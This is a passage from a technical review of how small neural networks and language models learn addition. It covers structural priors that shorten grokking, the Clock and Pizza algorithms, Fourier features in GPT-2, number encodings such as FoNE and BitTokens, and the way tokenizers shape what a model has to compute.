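If weight growth causes the stalls, preventing it should remove them. Howe kept the sum grouping at full strength and held the weight norm at 45 throughout training. All ten runs generalised, at a median of 8.6 times the baseline speed. This speed-up is the combined effect of the grouping and the fixed norm. Replaying a baseline run's weight norm gave a speed-up of 6.6 times, and fading the grouping out over the first 10,000 epochs gave 1.7 times. Combining the grouping with Grokfast at its standard strength stalled all ten runs.

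For any single method, going from 8 of 10 successes to 10 of 10 could easily be luck. Howe therefore pooled the runs from two of the methods at two strengths. None of these 40 runs stalled, compared with 6 of 20 without the methods.

The second paper found that when only the weights were limited, plain training at exactly the best norm was as fast as the fastest combination Howe tried, which joined the commuted-pairs grouping to a fixed norm and reached a median speed-up of 17 times in five runs. Supplying structure helped only away from that norm. Each ten-unit increase in the norm multiplied the time to generalise by at least 31 in plain training, but by only 1.22 with a structural prior. In this setting, then, the correct structure mainly protects against a badly chosen norm and adds little speed if the researcher already knows the best one.

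Comparing every training pair with every other also makes each epoch take about 1.5 times as long. Without a limit on the weights, the sum grouping did not reduce the number of epochs enough to make up for this, so the typical run took longer overall.

Commuted pairs did better than the sum grouping on both counts, with 15 successes in 15 runs and a speed-up of 2.7 times without any limit on the weights. This grouping uses no labels, but it does use the outside knowledge that the order of the two numbers makes no difference. With 30 per cent of the pairs in the training set, only about 30 per cent of the unseen pairs have their mirror image there. A network that had only memorised the training answers and learned to ignore order would fail on the other 70 per cent or so, so the successful networks must have learned much more than the symmetry they were given.

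Howe also found that applying the prior only during the first 2,000 epochs, 4 per cent of the maximum training time, worked better than keeping it on throughout. All ten runs generalised, at a median of 2.7 times the baseline speed. Under continuous use, eight of ten generalised, at a median of 1.25 times. A later window of the same length gave 2.1 times the baseline speed. Since even this window beat continuous use, much of the gain probably comes from switching the prior off, which lets weight decay shrink the weights again. The early window did better than the later one partly because a later intervention cannot shorten the time that has already passed.

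Jeong and colleagues also paused 20 runs in the middle of training, at step 5,000, and rotated the embeddings part of the way towards the 16 directions they had calculated. This avoids the problem of weight size, because a rotation doesn't change the size of the weights. The networks then generalised 2.4 times sooner, compared with 1.1 times sooner after a rotation by the same angle towards random directions. On both tasks, briefly moving the network towards the right structure had a lasting effect, even though later updates could have undone it.

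Howe found the same contrast between groupings on modular multiplication and in networks of different depths, with and without normalisation layers. On some other tasks the networks generalised before they had memorised the training data, so there was no delay between memorising and generalising for supplied structure to shorten. Structure may still help in such cases, because that delay is only part of the time a network needs to learn a task. When Jeong and colleagues trained on small batches of examples, the delay almost disappeared, but networks confined to the right directions still generalised 74 times sooner with one optimiser and 22 times sooner with another.

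### What the internal measurements show

Howe tracked two measures inside the networks. The first was the share of the embeddings' Fourier power carried by their eight strongest frequencies, which is high when the numbers lie on a few circles. The second was how much more similar the network's representations were for unseen pairs with the same sum than for pairs with different sums. With the sum grouping, the second measure rose thousands of epochs before accuracy did. Across all 95 runs of the first paper, no network generalised before at least one measure had passed a threshold. Every network whose eight strongest frequencies came to carry more than 80 per cent of the power generalised.

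Howe takes this as evidence that the delay is the time a network needs to form the right structure, but the measurements are only correlations. Howe later tried to predict from internal signals when a network would generalise (*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, 2026). For modular arithmetic, no predictor worked when false alarms were limited to 5 per cent. Some networks that never generalised showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before their accuracy jumped. Partial structure is therefore weak evidence that a network is about to generalise.

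Most conditions in the two papers had between 3 and 15 runs. That is enough to detect a difference as large as 14 of 15 versus 0 of 20, but not to rank the groupings that worked. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) reports that repeating experiments with several seeds overturned three striking conclusions drawn from single runs in the same project. Howe's medians, some from five runs, deserve similar caution. The two papers also cover only modular arithmetic and very small networks, although Howe has since used contrastive priors on networks that classify handwritten digits.

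Neither paper establishes which algorithm the networks learned, because the Clock and the Pizza could both produce the concentration of Fourier power that Howe measured.

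## Two algorithms that use the same circular representation

A network that places the numbers on circles still has to combine the two angles, which it can do in more than one way. The Clock and Pizza algorithms start from the same embeddings and give the same answers but use different operations, so comparing them tests whether a representation determines the algorithm.

### The Clock

Write θ_a = 2πka/p for the angle of the number a on the circle with frequency k. The embedding of a on this circle is the point (cos θ_a, sin θ_a). The Clock finds the angle of a + b by multiplying coordinates:

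cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a · cos θ_b − sin θ_a · sin θ_b

sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a · cos θ_b + cos θ_a · sin θ_b

These two values are the coordinates of a + b on the same circle. The network then compares them with the point of each candidate answer c:

Clock score = cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

The score is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise. All pairs with the same sum end up at the same point, so the distance between a and b does not affect the score.

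Nanda and colleagues found this computation in their transformer. It requires multiplying one input by another, which plain layers of neurons can only approximate. An attention layer can multiply inputs more directly, because it computes weights from the input numbers and multiplies those weights by vectors that also depend on the input numbers.

### The Pizza

The Pizza avoids this multiplication by averaging the two embeddings. Trigonometry gives the average as:

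cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) · [cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2)]

The part in square brackets is a point at half the angle of a + b. The absolute value of the factor in front, |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, is the average's distance from the centre of the circle. If the factor is negative, the average points in the opposite direction. The averages of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the region closest to that line consists of two opposite slices, like those of a pizza.

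To get from half the angle to the full angle, the network has to double it. This also takes care of the negative factor, because half a turn becomes a full turn when doubled. Neurons can approximate the doubling with absolute values:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides agree exactly at 0, 45 and 90 degrees and differ by at most 0.17 in between. The same formula with the axes turned by 45 degrees approximates sin 2t. A network can easily compute an absolute value with two standard neurons, though trained networks use more. *The Clock and the Pizza* analyzes one trained network and finds 44 neurons that use a single circle, whose combined output closely follows a cosine of the doubled angle.

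The Pizza never restores the average to full length, so the length remains as a factor in the score:

Pizza score = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

### Why the Pizza needs several circles

For 60 + 12 = 72, with p = 97 and k = 1, the difference a − b is 48. On the circle, 60 is at 222.7 degrees and 12 is at 44.5 degrees, so they are almost opposite each other. Their average has length |cos(48π/97)|, or about 0.016. It points at 133.6 degrees, half the angle of 72, but it is so close to the centre that a little noise could push it into another slice. The average for 70 + 22 = 92 is equally close to the centre, because a − b is also 48.

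On this circle, the Clock's scores for neighbouring answers such as 72 and 73 differ by about 0.002. The Pizza multiplies both scores by 0.016, which shrinks the gap to about 0.00003.

A second circle solves the problem for this pair. At k = 2, the numbers 60 and 12 are less than four degrees apart, and their average has a length of 0.9995. This circle nearly fails when the numbers differ by about 24, but for those pairs the first circle still gives a length of 0.71. Like the Clock, the Pizza needs several frequencies to separate neighbouring answers, but it also needs them because each circle nearly fails on some pairs.

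In one trained Pizza network, keeping only one circle reduced accuracy to 32.8 per cent, while keeping the three strongest gave 91.4 per cent. Each of these three had a companion circle at twice its frequency, which places numbers that are nearly opposite on the original circle next to each other. With all six circles, the network answered every pair correctly. A Clock network needed only its three strongest circles to answer every pair correctly.

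### How to tell the two apart

The researchers found the two algorithms in small transformers trained on addition modulo 59. To classify networks automatically, they defined two measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, which Zhong and Andreas later applied to random transformers.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a candidate's score responds to changes in the two embeddings. The gradient for each embedding is the direction of change that raises the score fastest. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so both gradients are the same and the measure is 1. In an ideal Clock with one circle, the gradients have angles θ_c − θ_b and θ_c − θ_a, which coincide only if a equals b, so the measure is lower.

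Distance irrelevance uses only the scores of correct answers:

distance irrelevance = average spread among pairs with the same a − b / spread among all pairs

The spread is the standard deviation. In a Pizza network, the score of the correct answer depends heavily on a − b, so pairs with the same difference have similar scores and the ratio is low, typically below 0.4. In a Clock network, the score depends little on the difference, and the ratio is typically above 0.4. If the two measures disagree, the paper treats low distance irrelevance as decisive evidence for the Pizza.

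The score formulas provide a more direct test. When the researchers isolated single circles in the typical Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. Accuracy dropped to zero at the differences between the two inputs where the Pizza formula predicts a short average. In the Clock network, accuracy did not depend on the difference.

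### Attention and width

The typical Pizza network had constant attention, which passes on a fixed combination of the two inputs, while the typical Clock network had ordinary attention. To study the transition, the researchers blended the two kinds of attention using an attention rate from 0 (constant) to 1 (ordinary) and trained many one-layer transformers at different rates and widths.

Low attention rates produced mostly Pizzas and high rates mostly Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary lay at a higher attention rate in wider networks. The paper attributes this to extra width, which benefits the plain layers, which can compute absolute values, more than it benefits attention. Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids that run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

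The architecture affects which algorithm a network is likely to learn but doesn't determine it. After several attempts, the researchers trained a network with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024 that counted as a Pizza on both measures. Not all solutions use circles. Among transformers with perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, only 34 per cent of those with one layer and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers met the paper's strict criterion for circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how these networks add.

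How the two embeddings are combined before the first layer also affects which solution a network learns. Among feed-forward networks with one hidden layer, those that received the embeddings side by side had much higher distance irrelevance and were less likely to form circles than those that received their sum. The sum already gives a network the average that the Pizza algorithm uses, up to a factor of two.

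### Architectures that avoid the delay

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, changed the architecture to remove the delay before generalisation. The networks were trained on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the pairs and ten seeds per condition. One change was a spherical constraint, which rescales the network's internal vector to length 1 at every step and limits the size of the output scores. In networks with this constraint and no weight decay, training and test accuracy rose together, and the networks generalised after 2,480 epochs on average, compared with 54,160 for standard networks.

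Yildirim also added Fourier features to the constrained model by initializing ten of the 128 embedding values as sines and cosines at five frequencies. This lowered the average only from 2,480 to 2,100 epochs, so most of the gain came from the constraint rather than the supplied representation.

The second change replaced learned attention with uniform attention, which gives every input the same weight. With standard normalisation, all ten networks reached perfect accuracy without the usual delay. These runs also used a slightly different optimiser setting, so uniform attention may not account for the whole effect.

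The evidence does not support Yildirim's suggestion that the constraint steers networks towards the Clock and away from the Pizza, or the paper's description of the Pizza as relying on memorisation. The Pizza networks in the original study answered all unseen pairs correctly, so they had not merely memorised the training data. Yildirim checked that the fast networks relied on a few Fourier frequencies, but networks using either algorithm would pass that test. Rescaling the whole internal vector does not rule out the Pizza either, because it leaves the relative lengths of the averages on different circles unchanged. Some of the fast networks may well have learned the Pizza, because uniform attention closely resembles the constant attention that favoured it in the earlier experiments.

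The spherical constraint did not help with every task. Jeong and colleagues also studied rearrangements of five objects, where eight of ten standard networks generalised within 100,000 epochs but none of the spherical ones did. The constraint therefore seems to suit modular arithmetic in particular, where it also sped up the learning of multiplication.

### When two networks run the same algorithm

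*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a single procedure for both the Clock and the Pizza, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Either remainder alone would fit several numbers in that range.

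A prime modulus such as 97 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the paper proposes an approximate version. A neuron tuned to one frequency responds to a group of numbers close together on that frequency's circle. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one such group. The groups for different frequencies only partly overlap, so adding up the evidence across frequencies makes the correct answer stand out.

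The paper proves that the number of frequencies this requires grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For p = 97, its formula implies that six randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of the correct answer's score. This calculation assumes that all frequencies have equal weight, so it leaves out the Pizza's length factors.

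In the experiments, most first-layer neurons in Clock, Pizza and feed-forward networks closely followed simple waves, and the number of frequencies grew roughly as predicted. Feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs used nearly all the available frequencies, about half as many as there are numbers. Adding a trainable embedding table or another layer reduced this to a handful, but the paper does not establish why.

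This is compatible with the differences between the Clock and the Pizza, because the two papers describe networks at different levels. *The Clock and the Pizza* describes the operation a network performs on each circle. The later paper defines the algorithm as the whole network's strategy, and compares it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The table gives four levels of description for the Clock, the Pizza, and the two networks from Sager and colleagues that used the equivalent of about 154 and 254 neurons.

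| Level | Two networks match if they | Clock and Pizza | Networks of Sager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | give the same outputs | Match | Nearly match (99.8 and 97.6 per cent correct on unseen pairs) |
| Overall strategy | combine evidence from several frequencies | Match | Match |
| Operation on each circle | combine the two angles in the same way | Differ | No difference found |
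| Circuit | distribute the work over neurons in the same way | Differ | Differ |

The appropriate level of description depends on what one wants to predict. Knowing the overall strategy is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network needs. Predicting which sums it will get wrong after losing some of its circles requires knowing the operation, because only the Pizza algorithm is less reliable for numbers nearly opposite each other on a circle.

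A network that generalises using circular embeddings probably follows the overall strategy, so supplying these embeddings may largely determine the algorithm at that level. It does not determine which operation the network uses, because that also depends on what the later layers can easily compute.

### Which frequencies survive

A random embedding table contains a little of every frequency, but training usually keeps only a few. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, investigated which ones survive. They kept the initial embeddings fixed across repeated runs and varied the other initial weights and the training data. Frequencies that were stronger at the start survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. Those that grew quickly, or shrank slowly, in the first few steps were also more likely to survive.

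The team then changed the strength of single frequencies before training. A frequency made much stronger than the rest almost always survived, and one made much weaker rarely did. This shows that initial strength influences survival rather than merely correlating with it. In another test, they built embeddings from two frequencies and set all the others close to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but the network sometimes revived a near-zero frequency instead of keeping the second.

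Researchers can therefore change a network's initial embeddings to influence which circles it uses, but they cannot fully determine the set. The networks in this study needed about three circles. They could not do the task with only one, and their error remained high with two.

Choosing a frequency gives less control than choosing an algorithm. Renaming every number a as 5a turns the circle with frequency 5 into the circle with frequency 1, and this renaming preserves sums. So two networks that use different frequencies can perform exactly the same operation on differently ordered numbers.

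### Initial scale and learning rule

The overall size of the initial weights affects when a network generalises. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) multiplied the initial weights of a feed-forward network by different factors and trained it on 70 per cent of the pairs modulo 113. The network grokked when the factor was above about 0.4. Below that, test accuracy followed training accuracy without a long delay.

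Both kinds of network learned Fourier features. The team measured how strongly each neuron concentrated on a few waves, on a scale where 1 means a single wave and 0.5 means an equal mix of a sine and a cosine. The average was 0.43 for networks that grokked and 0.53 for those that learned steadily.

The circuits differed more than the features. In the steady regime, networks with smaller initial weights lost less accuracy when the team deleted their smallest weights. In the grokking regime, the initial scale made little difference. The advantage of smaller initial weights disappeared when the team trained on batches of 200 examples instead of 64. The team did not test whether the networks used the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, and its Fourier measure cannot distinguish the two.

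Sager and colleagues varied the learning rule, which determines how training calculates each neuron's learning signal and turns it into weight changes. In their standard set-up, weight decay overwhelms weak learning signals, and about 84 of the 256 neurons ended up nearly unused. When they equalised the signals, all the neurons stayed in use.

The figures of 154 and 254 neurons come from this formula, in which a_j is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights:

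effective number of neurons = (Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²

If all 256 neurons have equally large outgoing weights, the result is 256. If only one has any, the result is 1.

To check whether the algorithm had stayed the same, the team fitted the Clock's formula to the networks' scores. The fitted formula classified every unseen pair correctly, and adding the Pizza's formula hardly improved the fit. Distance irrelevance was at least 0.976 in every run, far from the Pizza's range. But the Clock's formula explained only 57 per cent of the variation in scores for the standard network and 42 per cent for the rescaled one. The checks therefore rule out the Pizza more firmly than they show that the two networks compute everything the same way.

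The learning rule can also determine whether a network generalises at all. Two alternative rules fitted the training data, but their accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. One sent the error signal back through fixed random weights, and the other kept only the sign of each weight's learning signal.

Even when two networks seem to use the same algorithm, differences in their circuits affect how quickly they learn a new task. When the team retrained their addition networks on subtraction, the standard network needed 640 epochs and the rescaled one needed 1,540, slightly more than the 1,410 needed to learn subtraction from scratch. Much of the standard network's advantage came from its nearly unused neurons. Removing them did not reduce its accuracy on addition, but it almost doubled the time needed to learn subtraction.

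## Number embeddings and tokenizers in language models that add

The networks described so far learned only arithmetic or similar puzzles. A language model learns its number embeddings from ordinary text, where numbers appear as prices, dates and page numbers, and its tokenizer determines whether a number is one token or several. Ordinary addition also doesn't wrap around, so the model has to get the size of the answer right as well as its last digit.

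### How GPT-2 added

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of addition in a language model in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". Neither number exceeded 260, because the tokenizer kept answers as single tokens only up to 520. After fine-tuning, the model answered 99.74 per cent of unseen questions correctly.

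To see how the model arrived at 108, the researchers converted each layer's output into scores for all possible answers. Some layers raised the scores of numbers close to 108. Others did this for every number with the right remainder. Layer 33, for example, raised the scores of all even numbers.

Both patterns are waves along the number line. A wave with period 520 can peak around 108, but the peak is so broad that it hardly distinguishes 108 from 107. A wave with period 10 peaks at 8, 18, 28 and so on, so it identifies the last digit but not the size of the answer. The sum of a few such waves peaks at 108. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

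Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long or the short waves from the outputs of the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or both. The table shows the accuracy after each removal, in per cent.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Short | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

The feed-forward layers thus supplied most of the information about size, and the attention layers most of the information about remainders. The model's errors were consistent with this. Without long waves in the feed-forward layers, its answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Its answers were off by less than 6 without short waves in the attention layers.

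The team also trained the same network on the same questions from random weights. It reached 94.44 per cent accuracy, and neither its embeddings nor its later layers showed the strong short waves. It had learned to approximate the answer without computing remainders, and was often off by one. Pretraining on text therefore changed the algorithm as well as the accuracy.

### Moving the embeddings into an untrained network

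Pretraining sets all of a model's weights, so this comparison could not show which of them mattered. To find out, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, which has 124 million weights in 12 layers, on the addition questions. Starting from random weights, it reached only 53.95 per cent accuracy. When they gave it the pretrained embeddings, froze them and started every other layer from random weights, it reached 100 per cent and learned much faster. The result held for all five random seeds.

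The transplant isolates the effect of the embedding table from that of everything else pretraining provides. Once the attention and feed-forward layers received suitable inputs, they learned to add from the task alone. GPT-2 normally uses the same table to score its answers, so the transplant probably supplied a suitable output format too. That may matter a great deal, because Zhong and Andreas's frozen random transformers generalised only when both their input and output tables were trained.

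The transplant experiment does not isolate the effect of the periodic part of the embeddings. The pretrained table also encodes the rough size of each number, and its values differ from random ones in overall scale, which by itself made a large difference in Jia's transfer experiments. The two conditions also differed in whether training could change the table. Transplanting the same embeddings with only the short waves removed would be a more specific test. Perfect accuracy fits the idea that the new network combined size with remainders, but a different method could also have produced it.

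Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger models also use Fourier features, based partly on the models' errors. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got a sum wrong, they were always off by a multiple of 10. The same was true of 87 per cent of errors by Google's PaLM-2. This is weak evidence, because a model that added column by column and failed to carry would make the same kind of mistake. The researchers could examine the layers of two open models, GPT-J and Phi-2, directly, and they found similar short waves.

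### Writing the digits into the embedding

If pretrained embeddings help because they contain waves with periods such as 10, one could write those waves in directly. *FoNE* (Fourier Number Embedding; Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this for numbers of any size. It encodes 12345.6789 as a single token, whereas the tokenizers of GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 split it into five (123, 45, the decimal point, 678 and 9) and a digit-by-digit tokenizer splits it into ten.

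Each digit contributes two values, a cosine and a sine:

cos(2πx/T) and sin(2πx/T), with T = 10 for the units, 100 for the tens, 1,000 for the hundreds and so on

Digits after the decimal point use the periods 1, 0.1 and so on. With three digits, the encoding of 93 is:

| Period T | Remainder of 93 | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 108.0° | −0.309 | 0.951 |
| 100 | 93 | 334.8° | 0.905 | −0.426 |
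| 1,000 | 93 | 33.5° | 0.834 | 0.552 |

Zeros fill the rest of the embedding. The angles for 15 are 180, 54 and 5.4 degrees. Adding them to the angles for 93 and subtracting full turns gives 288, 28.8 and about 38.9 degrees, which are the angles for 108. The carry from the units to the tens needs no separate step, because the angle on the tens circle also depends on the units digit. The method reads off each digit of the answer by taking two values from the network's final vector and picking the digit from 0 to 9 whose point on a circle best matches them.

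The researchers trained small transformers from scratch with this encoding and with three alternatives. One of these, xVal, also uses a single token per number, but it represents the number by scaling one learned vector in proportion to the number's value. Accuracies are percentages, and token counts are for the longest number in the addition task.

| Encoding | Tokens | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
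|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 1 | 100 | 100 | 98.56 |
| One token per digit | 7 | 99.85 | 99.71 | 81.21 |
| Ordinary tokenizer | 3 | 97.94 | 91.66 | 8.05 |
| xVal | 1 | 0.44 | 3.41 | 0 |

With enough training data, every method except xVal came close to solving addition, so these methods differed mainly in how much data they needed. On six-digit decimals, FoNE reached 99 per cent accuracy with 64 times fewer examples than the digit-by-digit and ordinary tokenizers. In the later conference version, Zhou and colleagues report that a transformer with 38 million weights, trained from scratch with FoNE, outperformed a fine-tuned Llama model with about a billion weights on addition, subtraction and multiplication.

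The failure of xVal shows that encoding a number as one token is not enough. The choice of periods also matters: accuracy on decimal addition fell to 1.52 per cent with a base period of 5 instead of 10, because digits such as 2 and 7 then map to the same point and the network cannot tell them apart.

The sines and cosines seem to matter mostly for speed. When the team instead wrote the digits directly into the embedding, so that 567 became the values 5, 6 and 7, the network reached 99.3 per cent accuracy on decimal addition after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE did better after six. The paper attributes the remaining errors to normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the network and makes those for 888 and 999 nearly alike. It is unclear from these accuracies whether a network given FoNE adds the angles.

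Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, explain why such an encoding suits addition better than multiplication. When two numbers are added, each angle of the sum depends only on the corresponding angles of the inputs. To multiply 15 by 93 on the circle for the tens, a network would have to repeat the rotation for 15 93 times, so it would first have to work out that the other number is 93. They argue that any network multiplying in this format has to decode the digits, multiply them, carry, and encode the result again.

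In experiments by Kreitner and colleagues, small language models with FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. This is consistent with the 98.56 per cent in the table because they used much harder problems, with up to 15 significant digits and a huge range of sizes. They also tried encoding the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition of angles but makes addition itself hard.

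Their own proposal, BitTokens, gives the model the 64 binary digits that computers usually use to store a number, along with those of its reciprocal. With it, small models learned addition, multiplication and division almost perfectly. Tokenizers that split numbers into several pieces still did better at computing averages. The researchers attribute this to the extra passes through the network a model makes when it writes its answer one piece at a time.

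### When a periodic pattern is usable

Finding waves in a model's embeddings does not show that the model can use them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings of different kinds of networks they had trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Most of the networks had about 300 million weights, and the tokenizer gave each number from 0 to 999 its own token.

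The first question was whether the embeddings have a Fourier spike, meaning that a wave with a period such as 10 is much stronger than waves with neighbouring periods. The second was whether a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of the embedding's values, can classify numbers by the remainder they leave after division. The probe scores 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification.

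| Source of the number vectors | Odd or even | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Chance | Chance |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | Chance | Chance |

Gated DeltaNet and the older LSTM are both recurrent networks, which read a text token by token and carry a summary forward. The LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but the probe could not recover the last digit from them. Even a plain count of each number's occurrences in the text showed spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

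Fu and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large. If embeddings have no power at a period and its harmonics, no linear probe can recover the corresponding remainder. But for any amount of power, there are embeddings from which even the best linear probe does hardly better than guessing.

Their proof uses embeddings with a single value, which places every number on a line:

position = A · (last digit) + B · (the number without its last digit)

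With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the number 13 is at 15.03 and 23 is at 15.06. All numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18, and those ending in 4 start at 20, so nine cuts separate the ten digits. With B = 31, the number 13 moves to 46, 23 to 77 and 993 to 3,084. Numbers ending in 3 are now mixed with all the others along the whole line. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches, and each stretch contains every last digit about equally often. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on A.

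A spike shows that the average embedding of numbers ending in 3 differs from the average for numbers ending in 4. A linear probe can use this difference only if it is large compared with the variation among numbers that end in the same digit. In the LSTM, the difference was too small. Adding residual connections, which pass a layer's input on alongside its output, reduced the problem and made the remainders partly readable.

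The team also changed the training text to find out where the usable structure comes from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequencies, the transformer's spikes looked almost the same but the probe fell to chance. Swapping the numbers in each text for a sequence from other texts lowered the last-digit score from 85.4 to 28.8. Leaving the text alone but preventing numbers from influencing one another lowered it to 45.0. The model therefore seems to learn remainders from both the words around a number and other numbers nearby.

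This distinction also matters for the GPT-2 transplant. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found spikes in pretrained embeddings, but the spikes alone would not show that a new network could use them. Fu and colleagues later probed the embeddings of GPT-2-small and obtained scores of 99.4 for odd or even and 99.9 for the last digit. They could not read the remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9. Even a very simple classifier can therefore extract the last digit from GPT-2-small's pretrained embeddings.

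Usable structure in the embeddings may also speed up later learning. When the team fine-tuned two of their transformers on addition with six and nine digits, the one pretrained on the original text learned much faster than the one pretrained on randomly drawn numbers. The random numbers may have harmed other parts of the second model, so the embeddings may not explain the whole difference.

### How the tokenizer changes the task

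In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. The tokenizer again had one token for each number up to 999 and split longer numbers into groups of three digits. To add 412,700 and 305,650, the model must produce two tokens. The second is 350, because 700 + 650 = 1,350 and the token holds only the remainder after division by 1,000. The first is 412 + 305 + 1 = 718, where the 1 is the carry. Each token of the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, even though the task is ordinary addition.

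With numbers of up to nine digits, the models learned embeddings with strong spikes. Probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from these embeddings almost perfectly. This happened with both optimisers, AdamW and Muon, and with both random seeds. Another probe projected the embeddings onto a circle and identified the last digit of 84 per cent of the test numbers.

The outcome was different when both inputs and the answer had at most three digits, because each then fitted into one token and no sum wrapped around. The training examples would look the same if the model were adding modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111, so the task does not favour any particular circle. The probes stayed near chance, and the embeddings depended on the optimiser and the seed. Muon produced spikes at periods unrelated to the decimal system. With AdamW, one run generalised after a delay and the other never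 did.

These two tasks differed in their supply of training examples as well as in their tokenizers. There are only about 500,000 pairs of short numbers, and the models were trained on each pair roughly a thousand times, while the supply of longer numbers is practically unlimited. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The one that cut numbers into groups of three digits led to readable remainders, while one that kept most numbers whole did not. This is better evidence that the tokenizer matters. But keeping six-digit numbers whole requires up to a million tokens, each of which appears far less often in training, and that could also have prevented the model from learning a good embedding.

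Changing the number base also changed the periods. Models trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the spikes appeared at seemingly arbitrary periods and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues argue that a model can split the task into two smaller ones in bases 10 and 15 because each is the product of two different primes, but not in base 16, which is a power of 2.

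The base-16 result also shows that wrap-around alone does not guarantee readable remainders, since digits wrap around in every base. The base-16 model may still have learned a circular solution. A prime modulus such as 113 cannot be split into coprime factors either, and the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed solved addition modulo 113 with a few frequencies that have no special relation to the decimal system. Probes for small remainders would probably miss such a solution.

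All these models used the same table for input embeddings and for scoring answers, so training them to produce remainders at the output directly shaped the input embeddings. A model with separate tables might keep more of this structure in its output table.

A tokenizer therefore changes which calculations a model has to carry out, because it sets where an answer is split. Researchers can combine the choice of tokenizer with information about digit positions, which matters most for numbers longer than those in training.

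### Correcting individual embeddings

Most of these experiments trained a model with a different encoding or tokenizer. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, instead changed a few embeddings in an already trained model. They first built a probe that assumes number embeddings follow a sinusoidal pattern and uses it to identify the number each one represents. They fitted the probe to some of the numbers from 0 to 999 and tested it on the rest. It identified nearly all the test numbers in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they studied. Its accuracy fell to zero when they shuffled the embeddings, so it had not simply memorised which embedding went with which number.

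In the Llama 3 model with about a billion weights, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted these four embeddings until the probe read them correctly, and left the rest of the model unchanged. On additions with one of the four numbers as an input or the answer, the error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent. On multiplications it fell from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent.

Only the embeddings changed, so this is direct evidence that the existing layers rely to some extent on the pattern the probe had found. The effect is small, and most errors on the affected sums remained. The researchers describe the scale of the test as anecdotal. Across all additions, only 4.6 per cent of the model's errors involved an input that the probe misread, so correcting embeddings could not have removed many errors overall.

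OLMo 2 32B was an exception to this pattern. Its embeddings showed little sign of sinusoidal structure, and the probe decoded them poorly. Yet the model got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong, fewer than the smaller OLMo 2 models. Its later layers may convert the embeddings into periodic features before adding, or it may add in some other way.

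## Marking digit positions so that addition works on longer numbers

When a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the network must learn which digits share a place value. People solve this by writing numbers in columns, with units under units and tens under tens. Transformers trained on short sums often learn those sums almost perfectly but fail on numbers only slightly longer. Researchers call the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training "length generalisation".

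### Why longer sums fail

A transformer processes its input tokens in parallel, so it usually needs a label for each token's position. The simplest scheme counts tokens from the start and adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. In 653 + 49 = 702, the units digits 3, 9 and 2 are the third, sixth and tenth tokens. In 1653 + 2049 = 3702, they are the fourth, ninth and fourteenth, so the network has to infer from the lengths of the numbers which digits have the same place value. Longer sums also contain positions that never occurred in training, and the vectors for those positions are still close to random.

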